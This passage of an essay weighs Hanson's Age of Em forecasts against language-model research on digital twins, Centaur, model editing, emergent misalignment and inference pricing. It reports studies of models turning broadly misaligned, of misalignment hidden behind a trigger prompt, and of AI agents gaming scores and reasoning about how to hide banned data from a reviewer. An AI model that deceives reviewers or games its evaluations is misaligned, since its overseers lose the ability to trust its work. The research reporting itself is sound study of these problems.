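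Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found a weakness in most studies of this kind. They divided every answer into the average answer to that question and the person's departure from that average. In a dataset where about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation in these departures was stable. Almost all of the stable part was specific to particular questions. For example, someone might like jazz and dislike cilantro more than most people do, but knowing this would help little in predicting how they answer questions in general. People's earlier answers recovered 58% of this question-specific part, and the language model recovered about 10%. Richer descriptions of the person helped only a little. Further training on human answers made the spread of simulated answers more like that of human answers, but it made the model worse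 at predicting who would give which answer.

In all four of their datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model. Park and colleagues' simulations, however, were clearly more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Differences in the questions probably explain much of this apparent contradiction. Park and colleagues asked mostly about attitudes and gave the model the person's other attitudes. Ahn and colleagues also found far better recovery on questions about support for policies than on the rest. Simulation seems to work when the person's record already covers something close to the question.

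Peng, Gui and colleagues reached a similar result with "digital twins", models that stand in for particular people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), they gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then tested both the twins and the people in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between a twin's answers and its person's averaged 0.20. Accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.748 with the full record, 0.746 with demographic facts alone and 0.734 with no personal information. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

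People tend to stay with a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed it strongly in a classic experiment that the literature describes at length, but not in a new experiment designed to produce the same effect. Peng and colleagues suspect that the classic result leaked in from the training text. If so, the twins reproduced what psychologists have written about the bias without having the bias itself. An accurate em would show the bias in both experiments. The twins also tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with correct answers.

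Digital twins also write differently from the people they imitate. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared stories by people and their twins in English and Chinese. The twins used a wider vocabulary but varied less, and their writing showed consistent non-human patterns in both languages.

Groups are easier to predict. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a small purpose-built model that runs on a laptop got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time on opinion surveys. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 80.9% of the time after seeing a few examples, and a statistical model using demographic facts was right 76.8% of the time. One would expect a system trained on many people's writing to capture group tendencies best.

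### Training on choices instead of text

A model might come closer to a mind if it learned from what people do. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain language, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, holding out a tenth of the participants for testing. The resulting model, Centaur, assigned a probability of about 64% (geometric mean) to the choice a held-out participant actually made, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks and 56% for Llama without the extra training.

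Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story of a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a game that had two in training. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

Most of these tests supply a person's earlier choices and ask for the next one. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that a poor model can score well on such tests. In one task, participants choose repeatedly between two options that pay off 80% and 20% of the time, and the odds swap without warning after fifty rounds. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on most rounds, because people tend to repeat their choices. But when the rule makes the choices itself, it never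 adapts to the swap. When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur make its own choices, some runs also kept choosing the worse option. Centaur's behavior also differed from people's in two other tasks, including one where Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored its options much as people do. An em would have to pass this kind of test, because its work would involve constantly acting on its own earlier choices.

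Other critics said that Centaur lacks human limits. ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025) quotes a news report in which Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, says Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, where people manage about seven. The digits stay in the model's input, so it doesn't have to hold them in memory as a person would. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects more generally that the model isn't constrained in the ways human thinking is, so odd instructions lead to wildly implausible behavior.

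Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University suspected that Centaur ignored the questions and relied on statistical patterns in the answers. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they added the instruction "Please choose option A" and found that Centaur kept giving the answers that had been correct in the original task, though they tried only four tasks. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, then replaced the content of each experiment with generic placeholders but kept the participant's past choices. The models lost about three-quarters of what the training had taught them and fell below chance, so they must have been using the content. Yet on new kinds of experiment, only three of the fourteen beat the best model without the extra training.

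More philosophical critics doubt that even perfect prediction would make Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step toward a unified model of behavior without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur never does the experiments and only performs one task, finishing a story about someone taking part in an experiment. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching human output can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. An economic forecaster can set that last point aside, because wages depend on output. The trouble with new kinds of experiment matters more, since an em economy would be full of situations that no human has faced.

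### Cultural technology or collective intelligence

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and think it is a mistake to view them as minds. A market price summarizes what many buyers and sellers know but loses most of the detail. A large model summarizes a vast amount of human writing in a similar way, and its users can reorganize the summary or turn it into something new. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants. Farrell and his colleagues argue that making models larger won't give them the abilities of intelligent agents, which act in a changing world, revise their picture of it and set themselves new goals.

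Another view accepts the same origin but describes the result as an emulation of humanity's collective intelligence. People put much of their knowledge and reasoning into text, so a system that predicts the text well must reproduce some of the reasoning. A model trained only to imitate should then improve quickly up to about the level of the best human writers and slow down there, because it has nothing better to copy. Further training toward measurable goals, or software that organizes many steps of work, could take a model past that point.

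The two views differ mainly over whether reorganizing what people wrote can amount to doing new work. Farrell and colleagues expected models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in new ones, which fits both the digital twins and Centaur. Their comparison with library catalogs has held up less well, because agents that complete sixteen-hour software tasks have to act, notice what went wrong and try something else, which catalogs don't do. The near-perfect scores on research-level mathematics also suggest that the additional training has taken models beyond imitation, at least in mathematics. On either view, copies of a language model lack what would hold an em clan together, the shared childhood and memories of one original person.

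### Caplan's objection

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, thought in 2016 that even ems would be less human than the book supposed. In a ten-point assessment on Econlib, he wrote that Hanson's whole analysis tacitly assumes "ems are just as human as you or me." Caplan doubted that simulations would be conscious, but he mainly argued that because employers would copy only a few people, they would choose the most "robot-like", meaning humble workaholics with little private life. He therefore called talk of ems' love lives and religion "silly". In a later post, Caplan (2016) said that most ems would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argued in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend anything on forcing them to comply.

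Hanson replied point by point in *Caplan on Age of Em*. He said he described ems in the ordinary language for people because the book would otherwise be unreadable, and that this implied no philosophical position. On whether ems would be robot-like, he argued that workers have always varied in how long they work and how readily they submit. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and historians still understand them by analogy with people today. He added that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical labor, and do not motivate the few hundred most productive people alive, whom he considered the best guide to ems. He then read the literature on slavery that Caplan had pointed him to, and reported in *Caplan Debate Status* that he still could find no rationale for ems so docile that they lacked human personalities.

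Hanson has the better evidence about which people are productive today. Caplan's argument is stronger if owners can also change the minds they copy, because they could then look for skill and docility separately. His claim about ems can't be tested yet, because there are none to select from. Companies own language models outright and train them to follow instructions, which looks more like Caplan's picture than Hanson's. But that compliance comes from training software rather than choosing docile people, so it is weak evidence about who was right about ems.

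### Forecasts that needed human nature

The dispute also produced a rough measure of how much of the book depends on ems being humanlike. Caplan had said that if he was right that ems would be robot-like, at least 90% of the book's details were wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan drew them from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology, went through them in *Hanson's Predictions* and lowered his figure to 80%. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside passages where he thought Caplan had misread him or had not really judged the forecast. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the remaining 19 (63%), and six of those disagreements came from his premise that ems would be robot-like.

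About a third of the sampled claims need ems with recognizably human personalities. The rest include the claim that whole teams would be copied together, which Caplan accepted even for robot-like ems. The sample is small, the two people in the dispute scored it themselves, and Caplan's choice of chapters left out half of the book's sections.

| Forecast about ems | What it takes from people | Do AI agents have it? |
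|---|---|---|
| They will be more religious than rich people today | A human upbringing and a human response to poverty | No |
| They will want leisure | Tiredness and boredom | No |
| They will have love lives and marry | Lasting attachment to particular others | Only in character |
| Copies of one person will feel like "super-twins" | A shared early life and a sense of self | Shared weights, but no shared life |
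| They will stay loyal to brands | Habits that last for years | Only if an operator saves them |

All five are human-mind claims, and "not yet testable" without ems. Telling a language model to play an em and asking it about God or marriage probably wouldn't test them, since the results with digital twins suggest that it would mostly repeat what people have already written on the subject, quite possibly including Hanson's book.

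The human nature of ems matters most in forecasts of what happens to humans. Hanson calls it a "reasonable hope" that ems will leave humans and their wealth alone, partly because they would rely on the same legal and financial systems and partly because they would have social ties to humans. Caplan thought robot-like ems would leave humans in charge, but humanlike ones would be dangerous. Ems would live through millennia in one human year, so even a 0.5% chance in each em generation that they would seize human wealth adds up to about 40% a year. Hanson replied that he had only meant to offer a hope. Only his argument about shared legal and financial systems could apply to AI agents, and only to agents that would lose something of their own if those systems broke down.

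## Minds that cannot be read and minds that cannot be changed

Caplan and Hanson's dispute over whether ems would be docile depends partly on how far owners could alter the minds they copied. Hanson thought owners could alter them very little, because engineers would have a working mind but no blueprint for it. In the chapter summaries for his book, he concludes that ems "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks."

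Tweaks could make an em run a thousand times faster or slower than a human, and Hanson's wage forecast was for a time when engineers would have found about a thousand useful tweaks. But the premise rules out redesign, such as removing one fault from a mind while leaving the rest alone.

Several forecasts assume that nobody can redesign ems. If so, human nature stays fixed, and what economists and psychologists know about people still applies. Owners can get better workers only by choosing better people to copy and by training one copy well before duplicating it. Hanson expected religion, marriage and early rising to come along with productivity, because an owner couldn't select these traits separately. His forecast that ems would retire also depends on the premise. He thought minds grow inflexible with experience, so ems would lose out to younger ones after a few subjective centuries, but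 an owner who could restore their flexibility would have no need to retire them.

The premise joins two properties. A mind is opaque if nobody can explain how its parts produce its behavior, and it resists change if nobody can alter it in a chosen way without spoiling it. Hanson inferred resistance from opacity, reasoning that engineers can't usefully reorganize brains because brains are poorly understood. But people can change something they don't understand if they can recognize the result they want and have a way to get closer to it in small steps. Breeders turned wolves into sheepdogs this way, over many generations, without knowing anything about genes. Hanson's inference is still reasonable for most machines.

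Researchers can test the two claims separately on language models. The opacity claim fails if developers can explain from the weights why a model behaves as it does, and the resistance claim fails if they can repeatedly give a model traits or skills it lacked.

### What researchers can read

Anyone with a language model's weights can look at every number in it and record every intermediate result while it works. The hard part is understanding what the numbers mean, which the research field called interpretability tries to do.

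A language model passes each word, or piece of a word, through a stack of layers. Between layers, it represents the word as a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that some traits correspond to a "direction" in these activations, a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the list. They can also trace some behavior to attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from earlier words to the current one.

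Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used both techniques to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They trained three copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations, to find out whether the same components were responsible for the bad behavior in all three.

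The researchers began with 50 questions, each paired with a good answer and a harmful one. For each retrained copy, they subtracted the average activations over the good answers from the average over the harmful ones to get a harmful direction. They then ran the original model with one attention head's output swapped in from the retrained copy and measured how far this moved the activations in that direction. They repeated this for 368 heads and kept the five with the largest effect for each copy. Three of the five were the same in all three copies.

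To check that these heads affected behavior, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the five heads' outputs with those of the original model while each retrained copy answered nine other questions, sixteen times per question. Another AI model judged which answers were both coherent and misaligned. For comparison, they also replaced the outputs of random heads from the same layers.

| Copy trained on | Misaligned answers | With five selected heads replaced | With five random heads replaced |
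|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Five of the model's 576 heads account for most of the bad behavior in two of the copies, and the answers stayed coherent. This is progress in reading a model. It shows where the change lies but doesn't explain what the heads compute or why bad investment tips altered them. The model was small, and there were only nine questions. The method also needs examples of the harmful behavior to find the direction, so it can look only for traits that someone has already thought of.

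Other results are just as partial. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found signs that activations recorded before any harmful training could help predict which questions a model would later answer badly. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction in which training moves the weights. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested this signal and found that it did not consistently track how the model behaved.

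### Reading what a model writes

Language models also provide evidence that Hanson's premise left out. Many now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and that text becomes part of their input. Hanson did expect ems to read the surface of each other's minds, by putting matching brain areas into matching states. A model's written reasoning can be read without this step because it is in ordinary language, and another program can search it.

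Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, relied on this. They built automated researchers, AI agents that devise ways to train bad behavior out of other models, and had a monitoring model read everything the agents had written, including their reasoning. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise its score, which one described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." In another case, an agent considered in its reasoning how to defend a banned kind of training data to the reviewer as a "generic pressure pattern," and the description it submitted was meant to hide that the data was banned.

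But written reasoning gives only a partial view. The calculations a model does in every layer to produce each word do not appear in the text, so it can reach an answer one way and describe a different way. The monitor could catch only what the agents wrote, so 2.4% may be too low. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and they suggest training future agents so that their reasoning shows more faithfully what they are doing.

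The half of the premise about opacity held. People did build useful, copyable workers without understanding how they work, though they did it by training networks rather than copying brains.

### Four ways to change a model

None of the main methods for changing a model requires understanding it.

The simplest way to change a language model's behavior is with a prompt, text placed before the user's request, such as an instruction to answer briefly or act as a tax adviser. It doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends when the text is removed. An employer could instruct an em in much the same way.

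Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with the response the developer wants. The software calculates the probability the model assigns to each word of that response, then slightly raises or lowers each weight it is allowed to change, whichever makes the response more probable. After enough examples, the model gives responses of that kind by default. Developers often freeze the original weights and train only a small add-on, which is cheaper.

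Training from human feedback suits qualities that people can recognize more easily than demonstrate. People compare two responses to the same request, and developers train a second network to predict which one people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model toward responses that the second network scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the second network and makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat.

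The fourth method adds a direction to the model's activations while it runs. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and others introduced a version that uses "persona vectors", which are directions for character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. To find a vector for "evil", researchers have the model write about a hundred passages given descriptions of an evil character, and others given descriptions of a harmless one. A judge model discards passages that are incoherent or don't show the intended character. The researchers then average the activations at one layer over the evil passages and subtract the average over the harmless ones to get the vector, v.

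To steer the model, they add v to the activations h at that layer for each new word:

new h = h + c × μ × (v / |v|)

Dividing v by its length |v| leaves only its direction. The number μ is the typical size of the activations at that layer, and c sets the size of the push relative to μ, so with c at 0.1 the push is a tenth of μ. In one example, the question is what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet, and an evil response is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. Subtracting the vector weakens the trait.

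### Training one trait and getting others

The best-known surprise from fine-tuning came in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Jan Betley and colleagues had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, while the original model never did. Training on only 500 examples had little effect. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), a researcher asks such a model for three philosophical thoughts, and it answers that AIs should rule the world.

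The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked after seeing which gave interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions chosen in advance.

One explanation is that training shifts the character the model plays. In human writing, someone who quietly puts a security hole in a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways too, and changing the whole character may be easier than learning one isolated habit. Betley's group found that training on the same code did no such damage when the user in the examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. If this explanation is right, Hanson's bundles partly survive in language models, because traits that go together in people also go together in what people write.

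How far the damage spreads is hard to predict. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models. Only two of the twelve became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights. This fits *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), in which alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four large model families tested. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues varied the topic of the harmful examples separately from the kind of task. A model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a bad medical summary.

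The unwanted change can also be partly separated from the wanted one. Schreiber and Goldstein saved the models at intervals during training and found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. By stopping early, they kept an average of 93% of the coding skill without the broad misalignment.

### Repairing ten faults

The study by Chen and colleagues measured how well developers, or agents working for them, can make a chosen change. It covered ten failures:

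- telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy)
- complying with disguised harmful requests
- obeying instructions hidden in documents
- seeking power
- deception
- making unsupported claims
- social bias
- leaking private information
- exploiting loopholes in a goal
- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with at most 7 billion weights. In each attempt, an agent read the earlier results, wrote up a training method before seeing how it performed, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests. The score on each test was the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one that the method closed. Agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if there is no improvement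 on any one of the tests. They weren't allowed to imitate a stronger model or train on test data. A method was disqualified if it made the model significantly worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke the bad behavior, the repaired models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

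Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

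In side experiments, the full system reduced sycophancy without eliminating it, closing 23% of the gap in one run and 29% in another. The agents also need a test to work toward, so they can't repair a fault that nobody has measured. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the concern that automated research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice.

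In a trial closer to commercial practice, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had some initial training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 arrived at a set of about 2,400 training examples that brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

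### Shallow, hidden and misplaced changes

The best evidence for Hanson's view is that these methods may mostly adjust traits a model already has. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish copies saved throughout training. They could extract persona vectors after 0.22% of the initial training on text, and adding those early vectors still changed the finished assistant. Later training reduced the expression of evil and sycophancy, mostly at the stage that trains on preferences, but left the directions those vectors represent in place. In Chen and colleagues' study, 74% of the methods trained a model on its own output, so the model could already produce the better behavior. Rao and colleagues also cite work showing that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response, and that models tend to drift back toward what they learned from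 the initial training text.

That looks something like a fixed nature with a few tweaks. But an employer who wants an honest assistant cares how often it lies, so making it lie much less often is useful even if it still can. The employer should worry more that the old behavior might return.

The evidence on whether good examples can repair a misaligned model is mixed. Askin and colleagues found that training on good examples of almost any topic and task brought misaligned answers close to zero. Rao and colleagues at first found that only 40 good examples undid most of the damage, but their good answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and further harmful training could corrupt the model again.

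Some repairs only hide misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned. Training on 10,000 helpful examples after the insecure code worked much better. With the coding prompt, only 0.41% of answers were then misaligned, though that was still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

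Anyone who can't read a mind has to test its behavior. Hanson expected owners to keep ems loyal by putting them in simulations they couldn't tell from reality, so that any unusual situation might be a test. Developers also test models in staged situations, and in their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model better at recognizing a test. Dubiński and colleagues' model passed the standard questions because they lacked the cue that set off the bad behavior, so a test can miss a fault even if the model never recognizes that it is being tested.

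Changes to a model can also miss their target. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised a large Llama model's misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adding an honesty direction reduced them only to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent hallucination by adding a persona vector during fine-tuning, so that training would build less of the trait into the weights, and removing it afterward. On one model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while hallucination fell only to about 77%. Training on the hallucination data had probably weakened the model's refusals, so the vector may mainly have prevented that damage. With a sycophancy vector, results on different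 safety tests moved in opposite directions. Scores on a standard knowledge test barely changed throughout, so a developer checking only those would have missed these effects.

The claim that copyable workers in general resist change has "failed". Developers routinely give opaque models new traits and skills, including the mathematical ability that has taken them beyond imitating human text. But developers can't yet make these changes precisely or be sure of finding every side effect.

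For ems, the claim is "not yet testable", because there is no em to modify. But Hanson's reason, that nobody would understand the brain, no longer seems sufficient. An owner could record an em's simulated brain activity when it was calm and when it was irritable, subtract one average from the other, and add the difference back without any theory of temper. That would work only if brains represent traits in a similar way to language models, which is unknown. Fine-tuning would be harder to apply to ems, because it requires calculating how each connection affects the em's answers, and engineers design artificial networks to make that calculation easy. If either method worked, owners would no longer have to accept the traits bundled with a skill, and Caplan's docile workers would be much easier to produce.

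## Cheap copies and the price of work

Hanson's central economic claim depends on little more than owners being able to copy a mind, even if they can't read or redesign it. Suppose an hour of some kind of work sells for a price p, and running one more copy of a worker who can do it costs c an hour in hardware and electricity. While p is above c, anyone with a copy makes p − c on each extra hour, so people add copies. The added supply of work pushes the price down until p reaches c, the subsistence price, where adding copies is no longer profitable. If p drops below c, owners shut copies down until it recovers.

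The argument has four premises:

- Anyone who wants to can make copies and sell their work (free entry).
- Sellers compete, and don't agree among themselves to hold copies back.
- Buyers accept a copy's work as a close substitute for a person's.
- Manufacturers can supply much more hardware without its price rising much.

In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new openings, and that ems have not organized to avoid competing with each other. In his 1994 essay, a few willing uploads in each trade are enough, provided there are too many to conspire over pay.

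He gave a fuller formula in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview about ems. The wage for a type of job falls to the sum of three things:

- the cost of renting and running the hardware
- the cost of training an em for the job, divided by the number of trained copies
- whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job

If training costs $1 billion and the copies work a billion hours, training adds $1 an hour to the hardware cost. Two sellers with equally good workers would undercut each other until neither earned back the cost of its training, so a second seller enters only if it expects higher prices for a while. In a small trade, the wage might therefore stay well above hardware cost.

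Hanson's book puts nearly all em wages within a factor of four of subsistence cost. McCluskey, reviewing the book, asked whether wages would be 1% or 50% above subsistence, and thought Hanson was hinting at 50%.

Copying should also remove most of the extra pay that able people earn today. An emulation of the best lawyer runs on the same hardware as an emulation of an average one, so the best can be copied as many times as anyone likes. In the passage Caplan quoted, Hanson expects ems to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than we do, because lawyers would no longer cost more than janitors.

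### Who keeps the gain

In an example with invented numbers, people charge $40 an hour for a job that an AI agent does equally well on hardware costing $0.50 an hour. Each hour of work that moves from a person to an agent saves $39.50. Who gets the saving depends on which premises are true.

Under free entry, sellers compete the price down to $0.50 and customers keep the whole $39.50.

If one company owns the only model that can do the job, it can charge $39, just below the human price, and keep $38.50. A lower price might earn it more. If charging $20 brought in four times as much work, the company would earn 4 × $19.50 = $78 for every $38.50 it earned before, and customers would get a larger share of the savings.

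If many companies have good models but there are only enough chips to do a third of the work, people still do the rest at $40 an hour, so the price stays at $40. Each chip can produce $40 of work an hour, so companies bid against each other until a chip rents for about $40 an hour.

| Case | Price per hour | Customer's gain | Model owner's gain | Chip owner's gain | Most a person can charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
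| Free entry, plentiful chips | $0.50 | $39.50 | $0 | $0 | $0.50 |
| One model owner | $39 | $1 | $38.50 | $0 | $39 |
| Many models, scarce chips | $40 | $0 | $0 | $39.50 | $40 |

When chips are scarce, hardware rents can rise to meet the price of the work. The price then equals the cost of renting the hardware, as Hanson's formula requires, even though nothing has become cheaper. A fair test of the claim therefore has to compare the price with the cost of making and running the hardware.

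In 1994 Hanson suggested that some families of copies might try to control prices by centralizing decisions about how many copies to make. A company that keeps its model's weights private can limit supply in much the same way, but it doesn't need the copies to agree.

Supply and demand set prices, but they don't determine who owns the assets that gain value. A person whose wage falls to $0.50 may still be better off if she owns shares in the companies that own models or chips. Hanson's 1994 essay describes people who spread their savings widely enough to stop working "yet get richer and richer." Someone whose only asset is the ability to work benefits only from lower prices.

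### Machines that help people, then replace them

For two centuries machines have mostly raised wages, so a forecast that they will lower them has to explain what changes. Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, did this with a standard growth model. He had announced a first version as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). Output Y depends on general technology A, labor L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K:

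Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

The exponents set how strongly output responds to each input. Labor is L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines intelligent enough to replace them. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker adds to output, which is αY/L.

An investor who buys a computer at price P must earn interest on the money and make up for the computer's loss in value as newer ones get cheaper. The computer must therefore bring in P × (I + d) a year, where I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall.

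At first the wage is lower than this amount, so nobody builds machines to replace people and U is zero. The wage is then αY/H, which rises with output per person. Ordinary computers help raise it by adding to output.

As computers get cheaper, the amount a machine must earn eventually drops to the wage, and investors start building machine workers. They keep building until machines earn just enough to cover their cost. From then on, people and machines both earn a wage of P × (I + d), which falls as P falls. Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which would cut wages by about 29% a year. Output would grow much faster than before.

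That version switches abruptly from one regime to the other. Hanson therefore added a range of job types, ordered by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do every job up to some border, and people do the rest. A person at the border earns the machine's wage multiplied by the human advantage in that job. As the border moves, the machine's wage falls and people move to jobs where their advantage is greater.

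In one of Hanson's examples, the human advantage is three times as large for the job three-quarters of the way along the range as for the job a quarter of the way along. If output per person also grows 22% a year, machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. Hanson did not report what happens to wages, but his equations imply that the machine's wage falls to a quarter of its old level. Because the human advantage triples, human pay falls about 25% while output per person more than doubles.

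In some versions, wages do not fall. If people's advantage over machines grows without limit toward the last jobs to be automated, pay can rise forever. Pay also rises with the economy if people keep wanting some services only from other people, perhaps for status. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson compared these jobs to mountain peaks still above water after a sea of machine ability has flooded the plateau. His example of machines both helping and replacing workers was the mass-produced car, which raised pay for machinists and designers and lowered it for saddle makers and stable hands.

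This model makes the forecast harder to refute with early data, because it predicts that wages will rise until machines become cheap enough to replace people in most jobs.

### The price of a token and the price of a task

Developers sell access to language models by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. Token prices are public, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the drop between April 2023 and March 2025 at more than tenfold for equal performance. But customers want finished work, and a footnote to Hanson's 1994 essay likewise specifies that em wages are "per product produced, not per time spent."

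Estimates of how fast prices are falling differ enormously, mostly because researchers measure different things.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest way to reach a given level of performance | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a whole test at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
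| Zhu, adjusted for quality | List price per token across the market at constant ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (40%) |
| Zhu, same models only | List price per token of models already on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold (7%) |

Epoch AI published its figure in September 2026. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price available at the time. They counted mainly models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, rated each model's ability from its scores on many tests and used 21,024 list prices to estimate how the price of a given ability changed from month to month.

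A buyer with a fixed task would choose the cheapest model that can do it, so the larger estimates come closer to the price Hanson had in mind. But those estimates depend heavily on test scores, and developers may have trained on the tests. Six of the nine main tests Zhu could check showed signs consistent with this. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it made his price index fall much more slowly under two of his three methods.

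Zhu's last row shows that sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, or a small one that does what a large one used to do. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025.

Prices per completed task are in dispute. Zhu withdrew a result about them that appeared in the first version of his study. His three price series now show annual log changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, each with a margin of error that includes zero. He had to assume that each model always used as many tokens per task as it did when Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, counted them in the summer of 2026. His data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so he can't use them to confirm or contradict it.

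Token use matters because agents use so many tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents working on programming tasks used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning question. At every step, the model reprocesses the full record of the agent's work so far. The cost of the same task also varies widely between runs. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI agreed that harder tasks often require more steps, a need that training alone does not seem to remove.

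Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving any given score fell, while the cost of running the newest and best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run its o3 model at full effort on an early version of the ARC-AGI test.

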